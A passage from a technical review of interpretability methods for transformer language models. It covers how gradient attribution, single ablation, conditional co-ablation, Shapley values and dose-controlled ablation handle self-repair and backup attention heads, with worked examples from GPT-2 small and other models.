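The correction, called GradDrop, repeats the backward pass with a different layer blocked each time:

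1. Choose a layer $\ell$ and set the gradient through its output to zero. For the estimate, this is equivalent to freezing the layer at its intact output.
2. Compute the estimate $\hat I_\ell$ for every component.
3. Repeat for each of the model's $L$ layers.
4. Add up the absolute values and divide by $L-1$.

The score is the average of this quantity over all prompt pairs:

$$\text{score} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}|\hat I_\ell|\right]$$

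The divisor is $L-1$ because blocking the component's own layer removes its entire effect. In a 12-layer model, the component with paths of +0.50 and −0.48 gets these estimates:

| Blocked layer | Number of layers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The component's own | 1 | 0 |
| The compensator's | 1 | 0.50 |
| Any other | 10 | 0.02 |

$$\text{score} = \frac{0.50 + 10\times 0.02}{11} = 0.064$$

This is about three times the uncorrected estimate but only an eighth of the direct effect, because only one of the eleven estimates in the average excludes the compensation. In a model with 36 layers, such as Pythia-12B, the score would be 0.034. Dividing the compensation among several layers doesn't raise the score either. If three layers contribute −0.16 each, blocking any one of them gives 0.18, and the score in the 12-layer model is again 0.064.

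GradDrop therefore makes it less likely that a ranking will miss a component with strong cancelling paths, but it doesn't undo self-repair. The separate estimates are more informative than their average, because the jump from 0.02 to 0.50 when one layer is blocked shows how large the compensation is and where it happens.

GradDrop needs $L$ backward passes on top of the computation for attribution patching, or the equivalent of $(L+1)/2$ if intermediate results are reused. Kramár and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In Pythia-12B, on a prompt about Barcelona and Spain with a corrupted version about Beijing and China, it greatly improved the ranks of the most important neurons that attribution patching had missed. Three of these neurons had direct effects that were 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times their total effects. In the first two, therefore, later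 layers cancelled at least 81 and 92 percent of the direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

The benefit was smaller when they averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tended to depend on the prompt. They recommend GradDrop for single prompt pairs but not for larger sets of prompts.

### Attention that shifts to another position

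For attention heads, most of the improvement came from a separate correction. A head uses vectors called queries and keys to compute an attention score for each position, and softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. When a weight is close to 1, a small change in its score barely changes the weight, so the gradient is near zero even if replacing the query or key would change the weight greatly. Kramár and colleagues therefore recompute the weights exactly after replacing a query or key, and use the gradient only to estimate how the change in weights affects the model's output. They combine this correction with GradDrop in a method called AtP\*.

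This brings the estimate closer to the effect of a single replacement, but that effect can itself be misleading. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of self-repair inside the softmax. If two positions carry the same information, lowering the attention score of one shifts its weight to the other, and the head's output hardly changes.

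The gradient is small for the same reason. Let $a_j$ be the score of position $j$, $s_j$ its weight, and $g_j$ the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. Then

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j} = s_j\sum_{k\neq j}s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

If all the positions with substantial weight have the same $g$, their differences are zero, so only positions with very small weights contribute to the sum.

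Suppose three positions have scores of 4, 4 and 0, and the output is the total weight on the first two. The first two positions have weights of 0.495 each, and the third has a weight of 0.009. The table shows how much output is lost when one or both of the high scores fall to 0.

| Measurement | Output lost |
|---|---|
| Lower either score alone | 0.009 |
| Lower both scores | 0.324 |
| Gradient estimates for the two scores, added together | 0.036 |
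| The same estimates with a softmax temperature of 2 | 0.237 |

The last row illustrates the remedy that Edin and colleagues propose. Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), leaves the forward pass unchanged and alters the backward pass in three ways:

- **Softmax temperature.** GIM divides the scores by 2 and recomputes the weights before calculating the softmax gradients. This makes the weights more even, so positions with different information count for more and the differences no longer vanish. (The estimate in the table would be 0.119 if the gradient also included the factor of ½ from this division.)
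- **Normalization.** GIM treats the normalization scale as a constant, which removes rescaling from the estimate.
- **Products.** GIM halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. If an input produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, their product is 180. Setting the input to zero loses 180, but the ordinary gradient estimate counts 180 through the query and another 180 through the key.

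The halving corrects double counting, not self-repair. Edin and colleagues call their solution naive because it assumes that a perturbation always affects all the interacting scores. A component that affects only the query should not have its estimate halved. If ablating a component lowers only one of the two scores in the example, the correct loss is 0.009. The temperature was also chosen empirically, based on results for one model on two datasets.

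Edin and colleagues looked for attention self-repair among the most important 1 percent of attention weights. They found it in every input, an average of 65 to 1,200 times depending on the model and dataset. These counts also depend on the thresholds they chose for treating contributions as similar. They tested for self-repair more directly in Llama 3.2 1B by ablating the two largest scores in each of these cases. Ablating both together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, and the temperature change brought the gradient estimate closer to this joint effect.

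### GIM on a circuit benchmark

Edin and colleagues tested GIM on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers four tasks and four models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. The benchmark uses a method's ranking of edges to build circuits of different sizes, replaces the edges outside each circuit with their values on a corrupted input, and measures the share of the full model's margin that remains. One score averages this share over circuit sizes, and the other averages the share's distance from 1.

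| Method | Average share of margin (higher is better) | Average distance from 1 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| Edge attribution patching with gradients averaged between the two inputs | 1.56 | 0.07 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 0.07 |

A share of 2.13 means that the circuits had, on average, more than twice the full model's margin. A method can achieve this by leaving out components that oppose the correct answer, such as the negative name movers. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM's lead may come from distinguishing supporting from opposing components more accurately. The share's distance from 1 more directly measures whether a circuit reproduces the model, and on that measure GIM ties with an existing method.

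Three of the comparisons also include a ranking based on replacing each edge individually, which avoids gradient error. GIM scored 2.24 against this exact ranking's 2.30 for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, 2.02 against 1.21 for the same task in Qwen2.5, and 2.47 against 0.85 for multiple-choice questions in Qwen2.5. GIM also had the smaller distance from 1 in both Qwen2.5 comparisons. Exact single-edge effects therefore do not necessarily give the best circuit, which supports estimating joint effects.

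It is less clear that the softmax correction is responsible. Edin and colleagues removed each modification in turn and tested the resulting rankings of input tokens. The table averages their results over six datasets and five models. Its two columns give the output lost as tokens are removed cumulatively, starting with the highest-ranked in one and the lowest-ranked in the other.

| Version of GIM | Highest-ranked removed (higher is better) | Lowest-ranked removed (lower is better) |
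|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Without the temperature change | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| With the normalization scale free to change | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Without halving at products | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The temperature change, the modification aimed at attention self-repair, makes the smallest difference, which suggests that attention self-repair accounts for little of GIM's advantage on tokens. Edin and colleagues expect gains on tokens to carry over to circuits, but these figures don't show whether they do.

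### Redundant heads in small transformers

*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) studied small transformers that reversed or sorted lists of numbers. Each transformer had four layers, with four heads and an MLP in each, for a total of 20 components. Ye ranked the components twice, once by the size of the gradient with respect to their weights and once by how much accuracy on longer lists fell when each was ablated alone. This gradient measures sensitivity to changes in the weights, so the results don't apply directly to attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a particular replacement.

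The gradient and ablation rankings of heads had an average correlation of 0.72 for reversal but only 0.27 for sorting, and one sorting model had a correlation of −0.18. In the sorting models, gradients tended to rank second-layer heads higher than ablation did, and last-layer heads lower.

Ye concludes that gradients overvalue these early heads. Ablating them individually lowered accuracy by only 3.1 percentage points on average, but ablating them together lowered it by 43.8 points. In one sorting model, ablating them individually slightly improved accuracy on average, while ablating them together reduced it from 73 percent to zero. The high gradient ranking was therefore less misleading than the single ablations about the heads' importance as a group.

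Ye reports that removing overvalued heads together did 14 times the damage that individual results predict, but this ratio uses the average loss for one head rather than the sum. There were 35 overvalued heads across ten sorting models, or 3.5 per model. If Ye removed all of a model's overvalued heads together, their individual losses would add up to about 11 points on average, and the joint damage would be about 4 times that sum.

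The gradients may not have detected the redundancy. They were larger in the first two layers than in the last two, and *CascadeFormer* (2026) hypothesizes that the distribution of gradients over depth results from a network's structure. If so, early heads would rank highly whether or not they were redundant. The joint loss also may not be due purely to self-repair. Ye counted a list as correct only if every number was correct, so small errors could combine to make many lists wrong even if no head compensated for another. Ablating equally large groups of other early heads would help distinguish these explanations.

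### What counted as the right answer

A gradient method scored against single ablations gets credit for reproducing their bias. The studies differ in how far they avoid this.

| Study | Ground truth | Does it avoid the bias? |
|---|---|---|
| Kramár and colleagues | total effect of replacing one component | no |
| Syed and colleagues | previously identified circuits | only as far as the methods used to find those circuits do |
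| Edin and colleagues, circuits | replacing all edges outside the circuit together | largely, but it scores whole circuits |
| Edin and colleagues, attention | ablating two attention scores together | for those two scores, though other parts of the model can still compensate |
| Ye | ablating one component | no, except in the joint ablation of the overvalued heads |

Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their ground truth gives less weight to components when later parts of the model compensate for their loss. They expect GradDrop to reduce this problem somewhat, but their experiments couldn't show it, because their evaluation would have counted it as an error if GradDrop had raised the estimate for a fully repaired component to that component's direct effect. They also give a statistical bound on the largest effect that AtP\* may have missed, but this is also a bound on the effect of replacing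 one component.

The choice of ground truth also affects whether to hold the normalization scale constant in the backward pass. Kramár and colleagues analysed a simplified case and concluded that this generally doesn't help for small components, because it usually makes the estimated effect of a single replacement less accurate. Edin and colleagues want to exclude rescaling, so for them the same change is an improvement.

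The circuit benchmark replaces every edge outside the circuit, so those edges can't contribute to repair. But it doesn't test whether an individual importance estimate is correct, or whether a ranking identifies every redundant component. If either of two heads can produce the answer, a circuit containing only one of them can score perfectly. Gradients from the intact run may also fail to identify the missing head if it is inactive in that run. Gong and colleagues found that GradDrop was only slightly better than attribution patching at locating GPT-2 small's backup heads.

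## Removing several components together

A researcher can find a head that is inactive in the intact run by removing the heads it would replace and looking for changes elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found GPT-2 small's backup heads this way. They ablated the name movers and kept the eight heads whose direct effect on the margin then exceeded 2 percent.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that only four of those eight heads behave like name movers. They also measured how much corrupting each backup head lowers the margin, before and after ablating the name movers. For head 10.2, the effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31. Head 11.2 went from harming the task (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24), and the effects of heads 10.6 and 11.9 grew by 0.10 and 0.07. But for heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, three of the four that behave like name movers, the effect changed by no more than 0.02.

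A threshold on a head's effect after the ablation can't distinguish a head that has taken over for an ablated component from one that was already contributing. A researcher also needs to know the head's effect before the ablation.

### More damage than the sum of the parts

Gong and colleagues zero-ablated the name movers and the eight backups, first one head at a time and then in groups. The intact model's margin was 2.57.

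| Ablated heads | Separate losses, added up | Loss when ablated together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Ablating all eleven components together does 1.9 times the damage predicted from their separate effects. For random sets of the same size, the actual and predicted damage are about equal.

Within each group, the joint loss is slightly smaller than the sum of the individual losses, so the extra damage comes from removing both groups together. Ablating the backups lowers the margin by 0.30 when the name movers are intact, but by 1.02 (1.30 − 0.28) when the name movers have already been ablated. About half of the original margin remains with both groups ablated, so other parts of the model must also be able to favour "Mary".

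### Splitting a joint effect into interactions

Suppose a model has a margin of 3.0 and two heads, A and B, that can each supply most of the answer. Let $E(M)$ be the margin lost by ablating the set $M$.

| Ablated | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0 | 0 |
| A | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| A and B | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The separate losses add up to 0.3, so 1.7 of the joint loss belongs to neither head alone. This is the pairwise interaction:

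$$I(A,B) = E(A,B) - E(A) - E(B) = 2.0 - 0.2 - 0.1 = 1.7$$

The interaction between heads A and B is the amount by which the effect of ablating one grows once the other is gone. Ablating B reduces performance by 0.1 in the intact model and by 1.8 after A is removed. Ablating A reduces it by 0.2 in the intact model and by 1.9 after B is removed. The increase is 1.7 in both cases, so the interaction doesn't show which head supplied the answer in the intact run and which was the backup, though the heads' direct effects can.

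With more than two heads, every subset can have an interaction of its own. Gong and colleagues use the standard decomposition

$$E(M) = \sum_{\emptyset\neq T\subseteq M} I(T), \qquad I(T) = \sum_{A\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|A|}E(A)$$

The effect of ablating three heads together can be split into three single effects, three pairwise interactions and one three-way interaction. The three-way term can matter even if all the others are zero. For example, if any one of the heads is enough to produce the answer, the model fails only when all three are ablated, so testing every pair would not reveal the redundancy.

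Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive the same decomposition for resample ablation. Their pairwise term has the opposite sign from the single-component interaction discussed earlier. For two heads in an OR gate, noising minus denoising gives −1 for each head, but their interaction with each other is +1 because each head matters more once the other is removed.

Components in series have negative pairwise interactions, meaning that once one is removed, removing the other causes a smaller loss. For example, the S-inhibition heads rely on information from the duplicate token, induction and previous token heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a negative interaction in all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with one of these earlier heads, ranging from −0.004 to −0.503. Backup makes the joint loss larger than the sum of the separate losses, while serial dependence makes it smaller, so a joint loss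 close to the sum may mean only that the two effects cancel.

Whole groups of heads can interact strongly too. Ablating the 26 heads of the indirect object identification circuit lowered the margin by 4.75, and ablating the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. But ablating all 144 lowered it by only 3.68, so the interaction between the groups was −2.52. The 118 heads outside the circuit raise the margin while the circuit is intact. Once the circuit is ablated, they push the model towards the wrong name, and ablating them as well raises the margin by 1.08.

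Measuring every interaction soon becomes impossible, because each extra head doubles the number of subsets. Ten heads have 1,024 subsets, 26 heads have about 67 million, and GPT-2 small's 144 heads have about $2\times10^{43}$. Testing only pairs reduces this to a manageable 10,296 but misses redundancy among three or more heads. Wang and colleagues avoided the search because they already had a hypothesis about which heads belonged together.

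### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues turned this use of a known group into a general score, conditional co-ablation (CoAx). It starts from a primary set $S$, which the researcher must supply. In GPT-2 small, $S$ is the three name movers. The procedure is:

1. Run the intact model and store its logits.
2. Ablate each candidate component $u$ alone and record the change in the logits, $\delta_u$.
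3. Ablate all of $S$ together and store the new logits as a second reference.
4. Ablate $S$ and $u$ together and record the further change from this second reference, $\delta_{u|S}$.
5. Measure the size of both changes and subtract:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(\delta_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u)$$

A component that has the same effect whether or not $S$ is removed scores zero, however important it is. A backup scores highly because its effect grows when $S$ is removed.

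The procedure takes 283 runs for 141 candidates, plus the intact run. Gong and colleagues ran it on the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B in six minutes, using 48 prompts and a single GPU.

The size of a change is a weighted variance. Let $v_i$ be the change in the logit of token $i$, and let $p_i$ be the token's probability in the intact run. Then

$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \text{average over prompts of } \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2, \qquad \bar v = \sum_i p_i v_i$$

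Subtracting $\bar v$ removes any shift that all logits share. Changes in the logits of very unlikely tokens contribute little because their weights are small. For small changes, $\mathcal{E}$ is about twice the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. $\mathcal{E}$ covers the whole vocabulary, so the researcher doesn't have to specify a correct answer.

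Suppose there are only two tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If ablating a head reduces the difference between their logits by 1, the size of the change is $0.9\times0.1\times1^2 = 0.09$. If the same ablation reduces the difference by 2 after $S$ is removed, the size is 0.36 and the score is $0.36 - 0.09 = 0.27$.

Squaring discards the direction of the change. This could be a problem for heads such as 11.2, whose effect on the margin switched from −0.36 to +0.24. Head 11.2's role changed more than head 10.2's did, but the size of its effect shrank. CoAx measures the whole output rather than the margin, so it won't necessarily rank head 11.2 low, but in principle it can miss a component that switches from opposing the answer to supporting it.

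Before squaring, the difference between $\delta_{u|S}$ and $\delta_u$ is exactly the sum of every interaction that includes $u$ and at least one member of $S$. With three name movers in $S$, there are seven of these interactions: three pairwise, three three-way and one four-way. CoAx captures their sum without measuring them individually, but positive and negative terms can cancel.

### Why the intact model can hide a backup

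Gong and colleagues prove that some backups cannot be detected by any score based only on a component's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model. They construct two components that are identical in all three respects, although only one is a backup.

Let $q$ be 1 while the primary component is present and 0 once it is gone. Let $b$ be the activation of a backup and $n$ the activation of an irrelevant component, both equal to 1 unless ablated. The output is

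$$y = q + (1-q)\,b$$

and doesn't depend on $n$. In the intact model, $q = 1$, so the second term vanishes and $y = 1$ whatever $b$ is. Without the primary component, $y = b$.

| Measurement | Backup | Irrelevant component |
|---|---|---|
| Activation in the intact run | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient of the output in the intact run | 0 | 0 |
| Loss when ablated alone | 0 | 0 |
| Loss when ablated after the primary component | 1 | 0 |

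Any score computed from only the first three rows must be the same for both components. This applies to single ablation and to ordinary gradient methods, however accurately those methods estimate the effect of single ablation.

The proof doesn't cover measurements of where a head attends in an intact model, or of relations between components, such as whether two heads tend to be active on the same prompts. It also requires a perfectly dormant backup, whereas GPT-2 small's backups contribute 0.57 to the margin before any ablation.

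### Finding GPT-2 small's backups

Gong and colleagues tested how well different scores rank the eight documented backups above the other 133 candidates. The table gives the ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. All eight backups are in the last three layers, so a score can do well just by favouring late heads. To remove this advantage, the last column includes only the heads in those layers.

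| Score | All candidates | Last three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | 0.603 | 0.691 |
| GradDrop | 0.665 | 0.739 |
| Ablation effect once the name movers are gone, without subtraction | 0.758 | – |
| CoAx | 0.941 | 0.909 |
| GradDrop after removing the name movers, minus GradDrop before | 0.938 | – |
| Co-activation with the name movers | 0.93 | 0.776 |
| Attention to the correct name | 0.96 | 0.788 |
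| Change in direct effect on the margin | 0.971 | 0.887 |

Most of CoAx's advantage over single ablation comes from comparing the ablated and intact states. Using only the ablated state gives 0.758, and subtracting the intact effect raises this to 0.941. The same subtraction makes GradDrop almost as good as CoAx. Higher-order interactions add little in this circuit, since a version of the score with only pairwise interactions with the name movers reaches 0.927, though it needs twice as many runs.

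Zero ablation exaggerates the gap somewhat. With mean ablation, single ablation reaches a ROC-AUC of 0.753 and CoAx reaches 0.974. Because only 8 of the 141 candidates are backups, even a method with a high ROC-AUC can rank many non-backups near the top. CoAx places four backups in its top eight and six in its top twenty, while single ablation places none in its top twenty.

Gong and colleagues tested whether removing any three heads with a similar effect would expose the same backups. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in lost margin, overall change in output and depth. Using these as the primary set gave an average ROC-AUC of about 0.40 on new prompts, compared with about 0.94 for the name movers. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much the ablation disturbs the model.

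Three other scores do about as well as CoAx or better at ranking all candidates, but each has an advantage specific to this test. The change in direct effect, which scores 0.971, is close to the criterion that Wang and colleagues used to select the eight heads, and it requires knowing the correct and competing answers. Using attention to the correct name as a score relies on prior knowledge of how name movers work. Co-activation measures how closely the size of a head's output tracks that of the name movers across prompts, and much of its success comes from giving late heads high scores. Among candidates in the last three layers, CoAx does better than all three.

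Comparing the methods on the five backups that Gong and colleagues identified without ablation is less circular. On these backups, CoAx scores 0.983, the change in direct effect 0.985, co-activation 0.955 and single ablation 0.444.

A method can find the documented heads without reproducing what they do. The responses of CoAx's top eight heads do support the behaviour, since freezing them lowered the margin by 0.90 in the earlier comparison. Gong and colleagues then ablated the name movers together with either these eight heads or the documented backups. The resulting margins differed by an average of 0.99 per prompt, compared with 1.24 when random sets of eight replaced CoAx's heads. They describe CoAx's result as a close match, which seems generous when the intact margin is 2.57. The match was better for the whole output distribution, with a KL divergence of 0.17 compared with 0.47 for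 random sets.

### Other mechanisms and models

Few other circuits have documented backups, so Gong and colleagues also compared CoAx with repair measured by freezing one head at a time. They used four primary sets in GPT-2 small and three kinds of prompt for each, and computed the rank correlation between the two measures across all candidate heads.

| Primary set | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
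| Name movers | +0.204 |
| Induction heads | +0.193 |
| S-inhibition heads | +0.066 |
| Duplicate token heads | +0.030 |
| Mean | +0.123 |

The correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases, and the 95 percent interval for the mean correlation runs from 0.047 to 0.201. This is evidence of some relationship, but a CoAx score only weakly predicts how much an arbitrary head repairs. Even for the name movers, where CoAx finds the backups well, the correlation is only 0.204.

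Part of the disagreement may come from the repair measure. Freezing one head understates its repair if another can take its place, and most heads probably repair so little that their ranking by repair is close to random. In addition, freezing measures whether a response helps the correct answer, while CoAx measures any growth in the effect on the output.

Gong and colleagues tested eight other models, the largest being Llama 3.1 8B, using the four strongest induction heads as the primary set. They removed these together with ten more heads chosen by each method, and measured how much worse the model became at continuing a repeated sequence. Removing the heads chosen by CoAx did more damage than removing random ones in all eight models, by an average factor of 6.70. But GradDrop, which uses only the intact model, averaged 6.86. Qwen2.5 raised both averages substantially, with a factor of about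 22 for each method.

GradDrop may do so well here because the additional induction heads are already active in the intact run, so there would be no dormant backup for it to miss. The test also gives higher scores for more damage, and Gong and colleagues found that the heads whose removal did the most damage in GPT-2 small were often not the backups.

### Averaging over every removal

CoAx measures a component's effect in two states of the model. A Shapley value, a concept from cooperative game theory, instead averages the component's effect over every combination of other components that could already be missing. Gong and colleagues cite Neuron Shapley, a 2020 method by Ghorbani and Zou, as an example.

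One way to compute the value is to ablate the components one after another, record the loss as each one goes, and average over every possible order. In the two-head example, A's removal costs 0.2 if it goes first and 1.9 if it goes second:

$$\phi_A = \frac{0.2+1.9}{2} = 1.05, \qquad \phi_B = \frac{0.1+1.8}{2} = 0.95$$

The two values add up to the joint loss of 2.0, because each head receives its own single effect plus half of the interaction. In general, the components involved in an interaction share it equally. The values count all redundancy, but they don't show whether B was active in the intact run or would take over only once the other head was removed.

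The average also gives equal total weight to every number of missing components. For GPT-2 small's 144 heads, half of the weight falls on states in which at least 72 other heads are already gone. The model can behave very differently in such states. For example, the 118 heads outside the circuit help while the circuit is intact but do harm once it is gone, and a Shapley value would average the two effects.

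### Separating redundancy from synergy

An average can also hide the kind of interaction behind it. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three binary inputs and an output that is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Knowing two of the inputs reveals nothing about the output, so the whole effect is a three-way interaction. Some Shapley-based pair scores are zero for every pair, which hides the effect. Others are +¼ or −¼ for each pair, which wrongly suggests that pairs interact.

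They propose three numbers for each component. Choose a list of components to study, and let $g_i(C)$ be the margin gained by restoring component $i$ when the set $C$ is intact and the rest of the list is ablated. Then

- unique contribution $= \min_C g_i(C)$;
- redundancy $= g_i(\emptyset) - \min_C g_i(C)$;
- synergy $= \max_C g_i(C) - g_i(\emptyset)$.

The reference point, $g_i(\emptyset)$, is the gain from restoring component $i$ while all the others on the list are ablated, not the loss from ablating it in the intact model.

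In the two-head example, restoring A gains 1.9 if B is ablated and 0.2 if B is intact. A therefore has a unique contribution of 0.2, a redundancy of 1.7 and no synergy. In an AND gate, restoring either component gains nothing if the other is ablated and 1 if the other is intact, so each has a synergy of 1 and no redundancy.

Aghilar and colleagues applied this to ten heads of the indirect object identification circuit, running all 1,024 combinations. They scored each pair by its strongest positive and negative interactions across all contexts, and the scores mostly fit the heads' known roles. The duplicate token head and the induction head, which supply the same signal, had a redundancy of 0.226 and no synergy. The induction head and the S-inhibition heads, which work in series, had an average synergy of 0.383 and almost no redundancy. The results for pairs of name movers are less clear,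 because the paper describes them as mainly redundant but its figures for the ten heads show more synergy (0.272) than redundancy (0.165).

The ten heads include no backups, so the backups stayed intact and could respond in every run. A second experiment covered 26 heads, including five of the eight documented backups. All five scored higher on synergy than on redundancy. Name mover 9.9 had a synergy of 2.56 and a redundancy of only 0.05, even though removing it barely reduces the model's performance.

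The reference point probably explains this. Ablating the rest of the circuit also removes the S-inhibition heads, so nothing steers a restored name mover towards "Mary". Restoring head 9.9 in that state lowers the margin by 0.53. The gain from restoring it rises when the heads it works with are also restored. This increase counts as synergy, and the head's overlap with the backups barely shows up in the result.

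The two negative name movers have the highest redundancies, 3.07 and 2.70. Restoring either one alone raises the margin by more than 1, but restoring it in the least favourable context lowers the margin by at least 1.5. Under the formula, this change counts as redundancy, but the fact that a head suppresses a name other heads promote doesn't necessarily mean it can replace them. These scores don't support Aghilar and colleagues' claim that the method separates redundant backup heads from synergistic pairs.

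### Choosing which removals count

All of these methods measure what a component does when other components are missing. They differ in which missing components they consider relevant.

| Method | Other components missing when the effect is measured |
|---|---|
| Single ablation | none |
| CoAx | none, then the supplied primary set |
| Shapley value | every possible set, with equal total weight on each size |
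| Unique, redundant and synergistic scores | all others on the list, and whichever sets give the smallest and largest gains |

To find what takes over when the name movers fail, CoAx uses only the relevant removal. A Shapley value includes that state as one among an enormous number. Aghilar and colleagues use the minimum and maximum, each of which may come from a single unusual combination. For long lists, their method has to sample combinations and may miss the true extremes.

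Because CoAx focuses on a primary set of components, someone has to identify that set first. A wrong choice can ruin the result, as the matched sets of three heads showed. Adding unrelated heads to the right set, the name movers, also lowered the ROC-AUC, to 0.92 with one such head, 0.84 with two, 0.81 with three and 0.74 with four. Leaving heads out is safer, since one name mover alone gave 0.94 and two gave 0.97. A researcher who is unsure about a head should therefore probably leave it out.

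Direct effects work well for finding primary heads that write the answer, such as the name movers. They would not identify a primary set of steering heads; finding those requires evidence from path patching or attention patterns. Once CoAx has found some backups, a researcher can add them to the primary set and repeat the search, reusing the intact-model measurements. A second round might find more backups in GPT-2 small, where removing all eleven heads still leaves half of the margin.

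## Ablating by controlled amounts and choosing the replacement value

A single deletion gives two measurements of a later component: its contribution with the removed signal present, and its contribution with the signal gone. Suppose a later neuron contributes −0.3 to the margin before the deletion and +0.3 after it. The neuron might switch on when it loses the signal. Or it might have been opposing the signal all along, in proportion to the signal's strength, so that the deletion only ended the opposition. Removing part of the signal can tell these apart:

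| Share of the signal removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron switches on once more than half is gone | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Neuron responds in proportion | −0.3 | −0.15 | 0 | +0.15 | +0.3 |

Ahmad and colleagues attribute self-repair to a counterweight already present in the intact run. This explanation predicts that the response will be proportional to the change in the signal, so to test it they needed a way to change a signal by a known amount.

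### A scale for the size of an ablation

Ahmad and colleagues used the true-or-false task from their check on rescaling and added Mistral as a fourth model. The two statements in a pair differed only in the fact they asserted. For each model, the researchers kept the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model. The margin was the average logit of the words for the correct verdict minus the average for the wrong one. Setting each model's one or two verdict neurons to their values on the partner statement reduced the margin by 53 to 57 percent.

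Let $a$ be a verdict neuron's activation on a statement and $a'$ its activation on the partner. If a researcher replaces $a$ with the value $v$, the dose is

$$\text{dose}(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a' - a$$

The intact value has a dose of +1, the midpoint 0, and the partner's value −1. At 0, the neuron signals neither verdict. Below −1, it signals the wrong verdict more strongly than it does on the partner statement.

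Suppose the activation is 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. For the true statement, $m = 3$ and $\Delta = -2$, so zero ablation has a dose of

$$\frac{2(3 - 0)}{-2} = -3$$

This does far more than remove the signal. For the false statement, $\Delta$ is +2 and the dose is +3, so the same ablation strengthens the neuron's "false" signal.

| Replacement value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
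|---|---|---|
| The partner's activation | −1 | −1 |
| The midpoint, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero | −3 | +3 |
| A dataset mean of 3.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

Mean ablation is neutral on average if the dataset has equal numbers of true and false statements, but it can be far from neutral for a particular pair. If the dataset mean is 3, a pair with activations of 3.6 and 3.2 gets doses of −2 and +2, because the formula divides by the small difference between the two activations. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 under mean ablation. In GPT-2 small, mean-ablating name mover 9.6 produced a dose outside −1 to +1 on 40 percent of prompt pairs, compared with 8 percent for name mover 9.9.

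Resample ablation is even less predictable. If the replacement comes from another statement in the same task, that statement is about equally likely to be true or false. A replacement with the same truth value as the original leaves the signal nearly unchanged, while one with the opposite truth value nearly reverses it. Averaging over many replacements then gives a moderate effect that few individual runs show.

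### Measuring a later unit inside the altered model

Setting the dose is only the first of two interventions. The second measures what a later unit does at that dose:

1. Set the verdict neurons to the chosen dose on both statements. At +0.5, activations of 4 and 2 become 3.5 and 2.5.
2. Run the altered model on both statements. Store the later unit's activation on the partner and the margin on the original statement.
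3. Run the altered model on the original statement again, with the later unit's activation replaced by the stored one.

The unit's contribution at that dose is how far the margin falls between the two runs on the original statement. It is positive if the unit supports the correct verdict and negative if the unit opposes it. This is a total effect, so it includes the unit's effects through other components.

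Ahmad and colleagues propose that, between doses of −1 and +1, the contribution follows a straight line:

$$\text{contribution} = \text{own} + \gamma \times \text{dose}$$

The first term is what the unit contributes from information that reaches it by other routes. The slope $\gamma$ measures how strongly the verdict neurons' signal affects the margin through the unit. With own = 0.5 and $\gamma$ = −2:

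| Dose | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (intact) | 0.5 − 2 | −1.5 |
| 0 (no signal) | 0.5 + 0 | +0.5 |
| −1 (reversed) | 0.5 + 2 | +2.5 |

This unit counts against the correct verdict in the intact run and supports it once the signal is gone, although its rule never changes. A researcher who saw only the first two rows could easily mistake it for a backup that had switched on.

The same formula does not apply to zero ablation, because the line describes an intervention that moves the two activations in opposite directions, whereas zero ablation makes them equal. The verdict neuron then sends the later unit the same input on both statements, so exchanging the later unit's activation for its partner value can only show the effect of information that reached it by other routes. If the response is linear, the example unit's contribution is 0.5 for any constant replacement, whereas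 the formula would give 6.5 at a dose of −3. Ahmad and colleagues apply the formula to zero ablation in one of their derivations, but elsewhere in the paper they also conclude that constant replacements can remove a unit's opposition to the signal but cannot reverse it.

### How well the line fits

Before testing any doses, Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true", "wrong" or "fake". Most were MLP neurons, and the rest were parts of attention heads or directions in a layer's output. The verdict neurons' signal could reach 81 of these units. For each unit, they fitted a line to its contributions at doses of +1, 0 and −1, with separate intercepts for true and false statements but a single slope.

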